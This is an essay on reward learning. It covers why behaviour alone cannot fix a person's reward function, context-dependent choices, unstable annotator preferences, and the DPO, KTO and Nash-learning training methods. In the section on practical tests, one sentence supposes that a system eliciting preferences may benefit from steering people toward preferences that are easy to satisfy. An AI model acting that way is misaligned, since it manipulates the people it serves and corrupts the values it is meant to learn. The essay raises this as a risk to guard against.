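Suppose Alice orders eggplant when the menu has only eggplant and turkey, but turkey when the caterer adds ham. The caterer has checked that the switch is real and has a model that predicts it, but she still has to decide what it shows about Alice's preferences. If ham misled Alice, the caterer should ignore the switch and send eggplant. If Alice cares about what else is on the menu, turkey is the better lunch for her whenever there is ham. If Alice has no settled preference between the two, neither order is much evidence of what she wants. More orders won't show which explanation is right, because all three can predict the same orders.

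### Any behaviour fits any reward function

*Occam’s razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Mindermann and Armstrong, 2018) proves a general version of this problem. It describes a person by a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, a rule that turns a reward function into behaviour. The planner covers everything about how the person pursues what they want, including their biases. The pair $(p, R)$ fits if $p(R) = \pi$, where $\pi$ is what the person would do in every possible situation.

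Any reward function fits the behaviour $\pi$ when paired with a planner that produces $\pi$ whatever the reward, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any reward function.

A more troubling pair comes from reversing both parts. Define the reversed planner $-p$ as the one that does with $R$ whatever $p$ would do with $-R$. Then

$$(-p)(-R) = p(-(-R)) = p(R) = \pi$$

If $p$ picks the best option, $-p$ picks the worst. Alice would order eggplant if she gave it a utility of 2 and the other lunches 0, and picked the best. She would also order it if she gave it −2 and the others 0, and picked the worst.

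Further observation can't distinguish them, because the proof already assumes that the observer knows what Alice would do in every situation, including whether she would add turkey to her box and whether she would rather have no lunch. The methods for finding dislikes all assume that people tend to take what they want. An observer who assumed the opposite would conclude from Alice's refusals of turkey that she loves it.

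#### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists often choose between theories that fit equally well by taking the simplest. Mindermann and Armstrong measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Reversing a pair adds only two minus signs, so the two versions of Alice are about equally simple. Other strange accounts are simpler still:

| Account of Alice | Reward function | Planner |
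|---|---|---|
| She wants nothing | 0 for everything | Does what she in fact does |
| She wants exactly what she does | 1 for whatever she picks from each menu, 0 for the rest | Picks the highest reward |
| She wants to avoid exactly what she does | −1 for whatever she picks, 0 for the rest | Picks the lowest reward |
| She likes eggplant, and ham misled her | Eggplant above turkey on every menu | Usually picks the best, with a bias |

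Every pair that fits must generate $\pi$, so none can be much shorter than the shortest program for $\pi$. The first three accounts need only that program and a few extra lines. The last has to state how strong the bias is and when it occurs. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers changed what they would pay for goods. A full account would have to explain why the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

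The first two rows are extreme versions of two of the caterer's options: that Alice has no preference, and that the menu is part of what she values. A learner that looks only for the shortest explanation will tend towards one of these extremes.

This part of the argument is weaker than the rest, and Mindermann and Armstrong state it only as a conjecture. The everyday account could be long without being longer than necessary. If the shortest program for Alice's behaviour works by storing her likes and then applying her biases, the everyday account is as short as any. Similar reasoning would also imply that physicists can't use simplicity to separate the laws of nature from the starting conditions of the universe, a conclusion many people would reject. But this objection doesn't remove the problem of the reversed pair, which is nearly as short as the everyday account, however short that account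 is.

### Telling an aversion from a mistake

A refusal is therefore evidence of an aversion only if the observer assumes something about how the person chooses. The observer can then also use other knowledge about the person. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) describes a shopper who picks up a tin of anchovies. The shopper may want anchovies, or may want tuna and have taken the wrong tin.

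Suppose that 5% of shoppers want anchovies and always take them, and that 30% want tuna, of whom 2% take anchovies by mistake. The chance that a shopper who took anchovies wanted them is $0.05/(0.05 + 0.006)$, or 89%. If the observer already knows that this shopper hates anchovies, and so starts with a probability of 0.1% instead of 5%, the chance falls to 14% and a mistake is much more likely.

Known values can also reveal dislikes that a person has never had a chance to show. De Font-Reaulx is confident that a stranger would not want a scorpion in his bedroom, because it would threaten his health. He proposes that the value of an outcome $o$ is its value for its own sake, $r(o)$, plus the difference it makes to other things the person cares about:

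$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i)$$

The impact on $x_i$ is the expected value of how $x_i$ turns out if $o$ happens, minus its expected value if $o$ doesn't. Suppose Alice doesn't mind the taste of turkey, gives being ill a utility of −10, and believes that eating the caterer's turkey raises her chance of illness from 1% to 21%. The impact of eating it is then $-2.1 - (-0.1) = -2$. She refuses turkey just as someone who hates the taste would, but her aversion will disappear if she learns that the turkey is safe. Her choice is right given her belief, but the belief is mistaken. De Font-Reaulx leaves open whether a system should serve what people want or what they would want if they knew the facts.

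The theorem still applies. The observer inferred from the shopper's earlier behaviour that he hates anchovies, and would have inferred from the same behaviour that he loves them if the observer had assumed the reversed planner.

#### How much the observer has to assume

People often agree about what someone else wants and where that person goes wrong, so they must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation alone. Mindermann and Armstrong call these *normative assumptions* and hope that a small number will be enough to infer preferences.

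A very modest assumption, that Alice would rather have ten dollars than five, makes the reversed pair less plausible. If she takes the ten, she isn't choosing the worst option. She could still be choosing the worst lunch, but a planner that reverses itself only for lunch needs extra code, so simplicity now counts against it. The observer can also study a person's errors where the goal is obvious. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that beliefs are easier to infer when the reward is treated as known, for example by assuming that a serving player gets 1 for winning the game and 0 otherwise.

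*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) suggests a broader assumption, *resource rationality*, which is that people use their limited time and attention sensibly. Their errors should then mostly be ones that save effort. Finding the worst lunch takes as much effort as finding the best and gains nothing, so the reversed planner becomes very unlikely. The assumption also gives more weight to choices that people make after longer thought. If Alice compared the lunches feature by feature because she wasn't sure what each was worth, the effect of ham should shrink when she has more time or knows the lunches better.

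This seems to me the right kind of reply, though it accepts the theorem rather than refuting it. Nobody can discover from behaviour alone that people are trying to do well. The caterer also still has to work out whether a particular effect of the menu saves Alice effort or reflects something she cares about. The details matter because inference with a badly wrong model of someone's biases can be worse than no inference, as Chan and colleagues found.

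### Sen's apple and the cost of redescription

The economist Amartya Sen gave the standard example of a good reason for a choice to depend on the menu. A dinner guest declines an apple when it is the last one in the basket but takes one when there are two. Adding an apple turns her refusal into an acceptance, which violates independence of irrelevant alternatives and even regularity. She is following a norm against taking the last piece, so her choice isn't a mistake.

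*Learning (meta-)preferences*, an online essay about how an AI system might infer what people want, compares a similar case with a joke about the philosopher Sidney Morgenbesser. A diner who takes the second-largest piece of cake to avoid seeming greedy is being reasonable. In the joke, Morgenbesser is offered apple or blueberry pie and orders apple. When the waitress adds that there is also cherry, he switches to blueberry. Both choices depend on an option the person doesn't take, but only Morgenbesser's looks like an error.

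We can make Sen's guest consistent by describing her options more fully:

| Option | Utility |
|---|---|
| No apple | 0 |
| An apple that leaves one for someone else | 1 |
| The last apple | −1 |

These are ordinary fixed utilities, and they predict both choices. But the same method would make Morgenbesser's choices consistent too, by treating "blueberry pie when there is cherry" and "blueberry pie when there isn't" as different options. If the caterer counts every lunch as a new option on every menu, her model becomes the universal logit again, and ten lunches need 5,120 utilities instead of ten.

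Zhi-Xuan and colleagues make the same point about a person who buys ten apples and then two oranges. If the utility function can take any form, a function that assigns 1 to that exact sequence of purchases and 0 to everything else fits the choices as well as a liking for apples does. This is the same kind of account as the one in which Alice wants exactly what she does. If every choice can be redescribed this way, no choice counts as a mistake, and there is no reason to help people avoid mistakes.

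A sensible rule is to allow a redescription only if the feature it adds also predicts choices in new situations. "The last apple" passes this test. If the guest wants to leave something for others, she should take the apple when she is eating alone. If she only wants to avoid seeming greedy, she should also take it when others will want one later but nobody can find out who took it. It is hard to think of a feature of cherry pie that would predict Morgenbesser's choices in new situations, unless he could infer something about the kitchen from its presence.

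The essay proposes instead that an influence on someone's choice is a bias only if the person endorses treating it as one. Most people would endorse ignoring options they aren't going to take, so the rule treats Morgenbesser's choice as biased. They would also endorse an exception for the cake, and in the essay's model the higher-level judgement takes precedence. The rule fits both cases, but people know their own higher-level preferences only roughly. A system that asks about those preferences can also influence the answers through its choice of questions, so the essay suggests using evidence the system can't affect, such as the person's behaviour over the past year.

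### Partial preferences

Armstrong has since proposed starting from *partial preferences* instead of preferences between whole outcomes. A partial preference is a simple comparison that a person makes within their own mental model of a situation. For example, Sen's guest prefers having the apple when she thinks about her hunger, but prefers leaving it when she thinks about the other guests. Neither comparison is an error, but each is only part of her view.

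A system would collect many such comparisons, together with the model the person was using for each. It would sort them by level, with "I want the apple" at the bottom and "I don't want my greed to decide this" above it. It would then combine them from the top down, using the conclusions at each level to adjust how it handles the next, until it had a utility function over complete histories of the world.

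The proposal suits comparative choices because it keeps each comparison together with its context. The main criticism is that it doesn't explain the hardest steps. To extract a partial preference, a system has to know which mental model the guest was using, and this requires much of the understanding of people that the method was meant to provide. The top-down order is also risky, because some of what people say about how to reason about values would be disastrous if a machine followed it literally, and mistakes at the top affect everything below.

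Critics have suggested relying less on hand-designed steps and more on large models that learn how people interpret one another. This approach would also need normative assumptions. A model trained only to predict Alice would not necessarily represent her values, since it could in principle predict her from the state of her nerve cells. Someone would still have to specify which of the patterns it finds to serve.

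### Preferences that people construct when asked

Perhaps Alice had no preference between eggplant and turkey until she saw the menu. Ghafouri and colleagues draw on the psychologist Paul Slovic, who argued in 1995 that people often build a preference when asked for one, using whatever considerations come to mind. People may choose A over B but give B the higher rating, or respond differently to "90% survival" and "10% mortality".

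Ghafouri and colleagues looked for annotators who had rated the same answer more than once in PRISM, a dataset of people's ratings of chatbot answers. They found 44 cases in which someone had given identical answers scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. They attributed 25 of these to people having no opinion, 14 to preferences constructed on the spot, four to confusion about the task and one to a real but unsettled view. One person rated a chatbot's reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. Another gave 87 and then 54 to a neutral answer about whether Kanye is a good role model, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second.

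These proportions describe only cases that the researchers selected for being inconsistent, so they don't show how common missing opinions are. The researchers also used the content of the cases to categorize them, so their finding that all the inconsistencies about generic messages came from people without an opinion is partly a result of how they categorized them.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, gives a better idea of how often wording matters. People rated how harmful prompts were, and some of the prompts asked for the same thing in different words. Across 281 such comparisons, a person's two ratings were usually close, falling within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but they were more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

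The best defence of using such judgements is that an unstable preference can still be a preference. If Alice picks eggplant in 75% of contexts, the caterer can reasonably record a weak liking for it. Ghafouri and colleagues accept this when her choices vary because she weighs real considerations differently. They object when she has no opinion, or when her answer follows the order of the options. Leaving out inconsistent people also makes the group look stricter, because those who were less consistent than the median rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average.

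#### Weak preferences and hidden differences

An even split can also hide a strong preference. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, distinguishes comparisons that are hard because the options are close from those that are hard because an important difference is difficult to notice. In his model, the log-odds of a choice are

$$\ell = \eta + \beta\,\Delta$$

Here $\Delta$ is the difference in utility that the person would find after careful thought, $\beta$ is how much attention they give to this pair, and $\eta$ is a default tendency, such as favouring the first option. If $\beta$ is near zero, even a large difference produces a choice near 50–50. Xing proves that comparisons alone can't separate the three quantities.

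Uneven attention can reverse a ranking even when most people judge every pair correctly. Suppose answer A is the most accurate, B is less accurate and C is obviously poor in style. People prefer A to B 55% of the time, A to C 55% of the time because C's confident tone hides its errors, and B to C 80% of the time. If each pair is compared equally often, B has a higher Borda count than A (62.5% against 55%), so a Bradley–Terry model ranks B first, although most people prefer A to both B and C.

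Xing found more cyclic preference than chance would produce in votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare pairs of language models. Uneven attention could explain the cycles, but so could other causes, such as a mixture of tastes. Developers therefore shouldn't take a near-tie as proof that nobody has a preference.

### Should a system aim at preferences at all?

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that preferences are the wrong target even when they are stable. A preference ranks one thing above another but doesn't include the reasons. It may mean that someone tends to choose the thing, likes it, or judges it best overall, and any of these can be true without the others. Without the reasons, a system can't reliably extend a person's preferences to new options in ways the person would accept.

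They also think that some values have no common scale. A person may have to choose between poverty in a democracy and security in a country without political freedom, and find that neither option is better and that they are not equally good. To represent this, they propose modelling a decision in three stages. The person first evaluates the options by several standards, such as fairness and comfort. The person then combines these evaluations as far as possible, which can leave some pairs of options unranked, and finally acts.

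The caterer can check whether an even split between two lunches means Alice values them equally. Suppose she splits evenly between eggplant and turkey, and her other choices show that a free cookie is worth 1 to her. If the two lunches are equally good, adding a cookie to the eggplant should raise its share to 73%. If its share stays near 50%, the lunches may be hard for her to compare, and the caterer shouldn't record them as equal.

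Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would have AI systems follow standards instead of preferences. The people affected would negotiate these standards, which would be appropriate to the system's role. On this view, a comparative effect can be one of a person's values without being something a system should promote. Alice, who enjoys her lunch more when her colleague Ben's is worse, might prefer that he get a bad one, even after reflection and however the caterer worded the question. That preference would then be one of her values, but a caterer who serves both of them should not act on it.

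The strongest objection is that someone still has to find out which standards people would agree to. The evidence would be people's judgements about what a good caterer or assistant does, and these can depend on wording and context, just as preferences do. A standard may be easier to judge than an overall preference because it narrows the question, but these problems remain. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also accept that reward learning can work for narrow tasks in which people are willing to trade off their values. Ordering lunch is probably such a task.

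### Is an aversion more than a low utility?

So far, an aversion has meant a utility below the zero point, but some people think aversion is a different kind of motive from liking. Simple animals such as roundworms tend to keep going when conditions improve and turn in a random direction when conditions worsen. An aversion gives an animal a reason to leave but, unlike a liking, doesn't give it a destination. In an open field, a single attractive beacon can bring people to an exact spot, but keeping them there with repellent beacons would take a ring of them.

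On the opposing view, this difference comes from where we put zero. Suppose a simple learning system makes each action more likely in proportion to the reward that followed. Adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the average adjustment, so with enough experience, a system that moves towards everything, but towards some things more strongly, learns the same behaviour as one with likes and dislikes. The zero point still matters in practice, because a large constant makes the individual adjustments much noisier, with the added variance growing roughly with the square of the constant. An animal that can experience only a small part of its world might therefore never learn what it needs to.

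The philosopher Richard Jeffrey's version of decision theory has a zero point of its own, the value of learning nothing new. If $X$ has utility $U(X)$ and probability $P(X)$, then

$$U(\text{not } X) = -\frac{P(X)}{P(\text{not } X)}\,U(X)$$

If a lottery ticket has one chance in 1,000 of winning and a win is worth 999, losing is worth −1. Losing is only slightly bad because the owner expected to lose.

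This zero separates good news from bad news, but the caterer needs to know whether Ben would prefer a given lunch to none. Ben gives turkey −2 and tuna −3 relative to having no lunch. If he is sure that he will get one of them, with equal chances, turkey is worth +0.5 on Jeffrey's scale and tuna −0.5. Turkey would be good news, but he would still prefer no lunch. Anyone who reports an aversion should therefore say what it is relative to.

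For reward learning, the two views differ most when a person has mixed feelings. Alice may accept chilli half the time because she loves the taste and dreads the heartburn, while Ben accepts it half the time because he doesn't care. A single utility of 0 describes both, but an antacid would change Alice's choices and not Ben's. The caterer can predict this without deciding whether dread is a separate motive. She can use de Font-Reaulx's formula, with a positive value for the taste and a negative one for the heartburn, as long as she asks Alice for her reasons.

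### Three practical tests

The simplest test is whether the person still endorses the effect after reflection. The caterer shows Alice both of her orders, gives her time to think and asks whether she wants to keep the difference. If she says she would always rather have eggplant, the effect of ham was probably an error. If she keeps the difference, as Sen's guest would, the effect is more likely to reflect a value.

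Reflection can be steered, though. Mindermann and Armstrong cite an experiment by Slovic and Tversky on a well-known puzzle about gambles. People disagreed about which answer was rational, and some changed their minds when the researchers argued for one answer. Whoever runs the test should therefore present the case for each choice, in random order, and ask again some days later. The system that will act on the answers shouldn't ask the questions, since it may do better if people end up with preferences that are easy to satisfy.

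A second test is whether the person can explain the effect in a way that predicts what they will do next. A guest who says "I don't take the last one" should also leave the last slice of bread. A fluent explanation isn't enough, because the choice blindness experiment showed that people will readily defend choices they never made. When annotators are split between two answers, the researcher can also do the explaining, by pointing out the factual error in one of them. If the split becomes 90–10, it came from a hidden difference. If it stays even, it is more likely to reflect a real tie or a lack of opinion.

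The last test is to change the wording while keeping the meaning. The caterer can ask which lunch Alice would like, which she would order and which she would miss more if it sold out. If the answer changes with the phrasing, the caterer should treat the preference as weak, or find out whether Alice understood the questions differently. Stable answers suggest that Alice's preference is real, but they can mislead when the caterer compares her with other people. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that one annotator may always read "helpful" as informative and another as emotionally supportive. Each will be consistent, but they will be answering different questions, so a researcher also has to ask them what they took the word to mean.

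## Training an AI system on comparative preferences

Suppose the caterer has decided which of Alice's preferences to serve and now wants a program that suggests a lunch for her each day. A developer would usually start with a language model that already writes sensible suggestions (the *reference model*) and train it to give high-reward answers more often. The unknown constants that made it impossible to tell Alice from Ben don't matter in this kind of training, but they matter again when the program has to decide whether to suggest anything at all.

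### Why the constants cancel

Developers don't train the model to maximise reward alone, because a reward model is reliable only for answers similar to those that annotators compared. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe the usual objective, which subtracts a penalty for departing from the reference model. For a prompt $x$ and a policy $\pi$, which gives the probability of each answer $y$, the objective is

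$$\sum_y \pi(y \mid x)\, r(x,y) - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the new probabilities are from the reference model's, and $\kappa$ sets the price of a departure. (Most papers write $\beta$, which is also the usual letter for how closely people's choices follow utility.) To find the best policy, define

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\kappa}}{Z(x)}$$

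where $Z(x)$ is the sum of the numerators over all possible answers, so that the probabilities add up to 1. Substituting this into the objective turns it into

$$\kappa \ln Z(x) - \kappa\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\Vert\, \pi^*)$$

The first term is the same for every policy, and the second is highest when $\pi = \pi^*$, so $\pi^*$ is the best policy. Adding a constant $c(x)$ to every reward multiplies both the numerator and $Z(x)$ by $e^{c(x)/\kappa}$, so this factor cancels.

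Suppose the reference model suggests each of three lunches a third of the time, and $\kappa$ is 1. Alice's utilities are 2, 1 and 0, and Ben's are −1, −2 and −3, each 3 lower than Alice's. For both of them, the best policy suggests the lunches 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. Adding constants to the utilities also leaves the best policy unchanged when the developer trains on many prompts at once, but it can change the policy when a task can end early.

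Now suppose the reference model also suggests having no lunch, as often as it suggests each of the three lunches. If having no lunch is worth zero, the best policy suggests it as often as the customer would choose it, which is 8% of the time for Alice and 64% for Ben. A developer can't get these figures from comparisons between lunches. As before, the constants also matter if the caterer wants to compare the scores of suggestions across customers.

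### Direct preference optimization

DPO, which trains on wins and losses without a separate reward model, uses the same formula in reverse. Solving it for the reward gives

$$r(x,y) = \kappa \ln \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \kappa \ln Z(x)$$

$Z(x)$ is very hard to compute, because it is a sum over every answer the model could write. But it is the same for all answers to a prompt, so it cancels when we put the difference between two rewards into the Bradley–Terry formula:

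$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp\left(-\kappa \ln \frac{\pi(A \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A \mid x)} + \kappa \ln \frac{\pi(B \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B \mid x)}\right)}$$

The developer then adjusts the language model until this probability fits the annotators' choices. Each adjustment makes the preferred response more likely and the other less likely, and the adjustments are largest where the model ranks the two in the wrong order. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could cause the model to degenerate.

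The quantity $\kappa \ln(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$ acts as the language model's reward for an answer. It is zero when training has made the answer neither more nor less likely, whether or not anyone wants that answer. In the example with three lunches, the rewards are 0.69, −0.31 and −1.31 for both people. The second lunch's reward is negative although Alice would gladly eat it, and the first lunch's is positive although Ben would rather go hungry.

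The developer's choice of $\kappa$ also has a large effect. Suppose Alice chooses eggplant over turkey 73% of the time, and the reference model suggests the two equally often. When the trained program suggests one of them, it will be eggplant 73% of the time if $\kappa$ is 1 and over 99.99% of the time if $\kappa$ is 0.1. Alice's choices don't show which of these two rates she would like.

### Kahneman–Tversky optimization

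Many companies have plenty of thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels on single answers, but few comparisons. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) propose training on these single-answer labels with *Kahneman–Tversky optimization*. The method borrows from *prospect theory*, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people judge gambles. Under this theory, people see results as gains or losses from a reference point. Each extra dollar matters less than the one before, and for a typical person a loss counts about 2.25 times as much as a gain of the same size.

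KTO starts from the log-ratio $r_\theta = \ln(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training. The value of an answer is

$$v(x,y) = \begin{cases} \lambda_D\, \sigma\big(\kappa(r_\theta - z_0)\big) & \text{if its label is good} \\ \lambda_U\, \sigma\big(\kappa(z_0 - r_\theta)\big) & \text{if its label is bad} \end{cases}$$

and the loss is the average of $\lambda_y - v(x,y)$, where $\lambda_y$ is whichever weight applies. The logistic function $\sigma$ makes both gains and losses level off, and $\kappa$ sets how quickly. The reference point $z_0$ is the average log-ratio of the answers the model currently writes, or in other words how far training has moved it from the reference model. To estimate this cheaply, the method pairs each prompt with an answer to a different prompt from the same batch, averages the log-ratios, and uses zero if the average is negative.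 So the model can't reduce its loss on a good answer by drifting away from the reference model in general.

Despite its name, KTO weights losses and gains equally by default, with both weights set to 1. When there are more labels of one kind than the other, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest giving good examples between 1 and 1.5 times the total weight of bad ones. For tasks such as preventing toxic language, they suggest that bad examples may need more weight. They also accept that people almost certainly respond differently to text than to money. The developer therefore chooses the relative weight of good and bad answers, which KTO does not measure.

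Because of this levelling-off, KTO makes only 7% of its maximum adjustment when $\kappa(r_\theta - z_0)$ is −4 for an answer labelled good, while DPO makes 98% of its maximum for a pair that the model misranks by the same amount. KTO therefore nearly ignores examples that conflict strongly with what the model has already learned. This helps if the labels are mistaken, but if they are correct, it can keep the model from learning the hardest examples.

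#### What the labels add

Good and bad labels could supply the zero point that comparisons lack. Ethayarajh and colleagues prove that adding a constant to a prompt's rewards changes the values in their formula but leaves every comparison the same. With the reference point at zero and $\kappa$ at 1, Alice's lunches have values of 0.88, 0.73 and 0.50, and Ben's have 0.27, 0.12 and 0.05.

But their experiments used datasets of comparisons, which they turned into labels by assuming that every winner was good and every loser was bad. They call this assumption naive. It would label the lunch Ben dislikes least as good and a lunch Alice doesn't mind as bad.

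Genuine labels wouldn't settle the matter either, because the model's probabilities have to add up to 1. If Ben labels all three lunches as bad, training makes all three less likely and something else more likely. That could be "no lunch today" or a lunch that nobody has labelled.

KTO's reference point is an average over other answers in the batch, not a measure of what people accept. *Personalizing LLMs with Binary Feedback* (2026) describes a related method, BCO, that instead averages over contrasting pairs to reduce bias and make training more stable.

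#### Comparisons with pairwise training

In the original experiments, KTO matched or beat DPO on models with between 1 billion and 30 billion parameters. The most striking result was on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where a model trained with KTO got 53.5% right and one trained with DPO got 40.0%. KTO still reached 50.0% when trained on only one answer from each pair. With another model, KTO still matched DPO after the researchers discarded 90% of the good examples.

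Later studies found smaller differences. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) trained models with both methods on the same pool of programs, which had either passed or failed their tests. KTO did better on five of seven measures, but never by more than 1.2 percentage points. On three measures in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026), KTO scored 33.8, 51.2 and 80.2, and DPO scored 34.0, 49.1 and 83.9. That study concludes that the choice of loss function changes scores by about 1 point, while the size of the model changes them by about 50. This is fair for DPO and KTO, but a third method, SimPO, scored 8 and 10 points below DPO on the first two measures.

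KTO treats $z_0$ as fixed when it computes each adjustment, although $z_0$ depends on the model. The adjustments therefore don't exactly minimise the stated loss, and *Explicit Preference Optimization* (2025) warns that this could in principle keep training from converging.

The type of data seems a better reason to choose between KTO and DPO than these scores. Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend KTO for single labels, especially when one label is much rarer than the other, and expect DPO to do better on consistent comparisons with little noise. Single labels are most useful when an output can be judged without comparing it to others. An output that loses a comparison may still be good, but a program that fails its tests is bad whatever the alternatives were.

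### When preferences form a cycle

DPO and ordinary reward models both assume that each answer has a reward. Suppose instead that people prefer lunch A to B, B to C, and C to A, by 60% to 40% each time. Bradley–Terry would need a gap of $\ln(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, for each pair, so the three gaps would add up to 1.22. But for any utilities,

$$(u_A - u_B) + (u_B - u_C) + (u_C - u_A) = 0$$

A different choice formula wouldn't help, because matching even the direction of each preference would require $u_A > u_B > u_C > u_A$, which is impossible. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) makes the same point about reward models in general.

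Developers can still fit a reward model to such data, but the result depends on which pairs annotators compared. If they compared each pair equally often, the best fit gives all three lunches the same utility. If nobody compared C with A, the best fit gives A the highest utility and predicts that 69% of people will choose A over C, when the true figure is 40%.

#### A program misled by circular choices

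A system that decides what to offer can create such gaps in its own data. Suppose Alice picks tuna over eggplant, eggplant over turkey, and turkey over tuna when she has two options. When she has all three, she picks turkey half the time, eggplant a third of the time, and tuna a sixth.

The lunch program has two hypotheses: either eggplant is worth 10 to Alice and turkey 5, or the reverse. Tuna is worth nothing under both. The program assumes that Alice always takes the lunch she values most, and that offering all three lunches reduces the reward by 1. It therefore offers only eggplant and turkey, for an expected reward of 10 instead of 9. Alice takes the eggplant, and the program becomes almost certain that eggplant is her favourite. Repeating the offer only increases its confidence, and it never learns that she would usually take turkey from the full menu.

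The program could avoid this by allowing that Alice may have no fixed ranking, and by sometimes offering a random menu even when this makes the results slightly worse.

#### Models that can represent a cycle

A *preference model* takes two answers and predicts which one people will choose, so it doesn't need a separate score for each. In a simple version, every answer has a position on a circle and beats those less than half a turn ahead of it. Three answers spaced a third of a turn apart then form a cycle.

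*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) tested a preference model of this general kind on four artificial cycles. The model predicted every comparison correctly, while Bradley–Terry reward models got between 50% and 63% right. No single ranking can get more than two of the three pairs in a cycle right.

*Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) tested the simple version, which gives each answer two numbers, on sets where three answers form a cycle and a fourth beats them all. The model failed to learn the cycle. When answers are placed on a circle, the fourth can beat the other three only if they all lie within half a turn ahead of it, and then they can't form a cycle. The paper solves this by splitting preferences into an ordinary ranking and a cyclic part.

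The cycles in both papers came from judging each pair by a different quality, such as honesty for one pair and helpfulness for the next. The experiments show that preference models can represent cycles, but they don't measure how often cycles occur in people's own judgements.

#### Nash learning

When preferences form a cycle, even a perfect preference model doesn't identify a best answer. Munos, Valko and colleagues (2023), in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback*, therefore treat training as a game in which two policies each try to give the answer that people prefer. The method looks for a *Nash equilibrium*, which in this game is a policy that wins at least half the time against any other:

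$$\pi^* = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{\pi'} P(\pi \text{ over } \pi')$$

Suppose a policy suggests the three lunches in the 60–40 cycle with probabilities $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$. Its win rates are

$$\begin{aligned} \text{against A:}&\quad 0.5 + 0.1\,(p_C - p_B) \\ \text{against B:}&\quad 0.5 + 0.1\,(p_A - p_C) \\ \text{against C:}&\quad 0.5 + 0.1\,(p_B - p_A) \end{aligned}$$

For all three to be at least 0.5, $p_C$ must be at least $p_B$, $p_A$ at least $p_C$, and $p_B$ at least $p_A$. This is possible only if $p_A$, $p_B$ and $p_C$ are equal, so the equilibrium is to suggest each lunch a third of the time.

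Munos and colleagues argue that such a mixture reflects people's different tastes better than a single winner does. In their example, three groups of almost equal size have preferences that together form a cycle. A tiny change in the groups' sizes makes a reward-maximising policy switch from always giving one answer to always giving another, but hardly changes the equilibrium.

The usual penalty weakens this contrast. If the groups make up 32.3%, 33.8% and 33.8% of people, the best and worst answers differ in reward by only about 0.02. If the reference model gives all three answers equally often and $\kappa$ is 0.1, a model trained the standard way would give them 37%, 33% and 30% of the time. That mixture comes mainly from the reference model, though, so an answer that the reference model rarely gave would stay rare.

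In a text summarisation experiment judged by a large language model, the best version of Nash learning beat a standard reward-trained model in 59.8% of comparisons. Munos and colleagues warn that this comparison isn't fair, because Nash learning used a preference model and the standard method used a reward model, and the two may have differed in quality.

*Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (2026) describes a method that generates many answers and finds the equilibrium among them, without further training. Its win rate was 4.0% higher than when picking the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry reward. On a second test, counting ties as half a win, it scored 50.5%, against 41.5% for a model trained by Nash learning and 34.2% for the original model. But in 73.8% of samples of 64 answers, one answer beat every other, so the equilibrium was that answer. Some of the gain over the reward model may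 therefore come from judging pairs more accurately rather than from handling cycles.

Cycles can also prevent training from settling. Suppose a developer repeatedly collects comparisons of the latest model's answers and retrains it. If the model mostly gives A, people will prefer C. Once C is common, they will prefer B, and then A again. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) shows that one common training method can cycle this way, and recommends gentler updates and a stronger tie to a fixed reference model. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds a stabilising step to Nash learning and proves that the modified version converges.

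#### Whether a mixture satisfies anyone

*AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026) defines an aligned policy as one that no other policy beats. But such a policy may leave most people dissatisfied. Whichever of the three lunches the program suggests, there is another that 60% of people would prefer. A random mixture of the three spreads the disappointment among people without reducing it. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) interprets the mixture more modestly, as a record of unresolved disagreement. The comparisons also lack a zero point, so if everybody hated all three lunches, the equilibrium would be the same unless "no lunch" was one of the candidates.

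The calculation also assumes that people judge a mixture by the average of its parts. *Preference learning along multiple criteria* (Bhatia, Pananjady and colleagues, 2021) describes two ways for a car to drive, A for comfort and B for speed, where 60% of people prefer A. Under this assumption, a half-and-half mixture should beat A only 45% of the time. But in the example, most people prefer the mixture to both A and B because it is acceptable on both comfort and speed.

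They therefore ask people to compare policies on each criterion separately, and look for a policy that does well enough on all of them, such as one that satisfies at least 40% of people on both comfort and speed. In their driving study, people preferred the resulting policies to the equilibrium of the overall comparisons. Whether people welcome a mixture probably depends on how often each of them encounters it. Alice might enjoy different lunches over a week, but a patient who asks about a dose once gets only one answer from the mixture.

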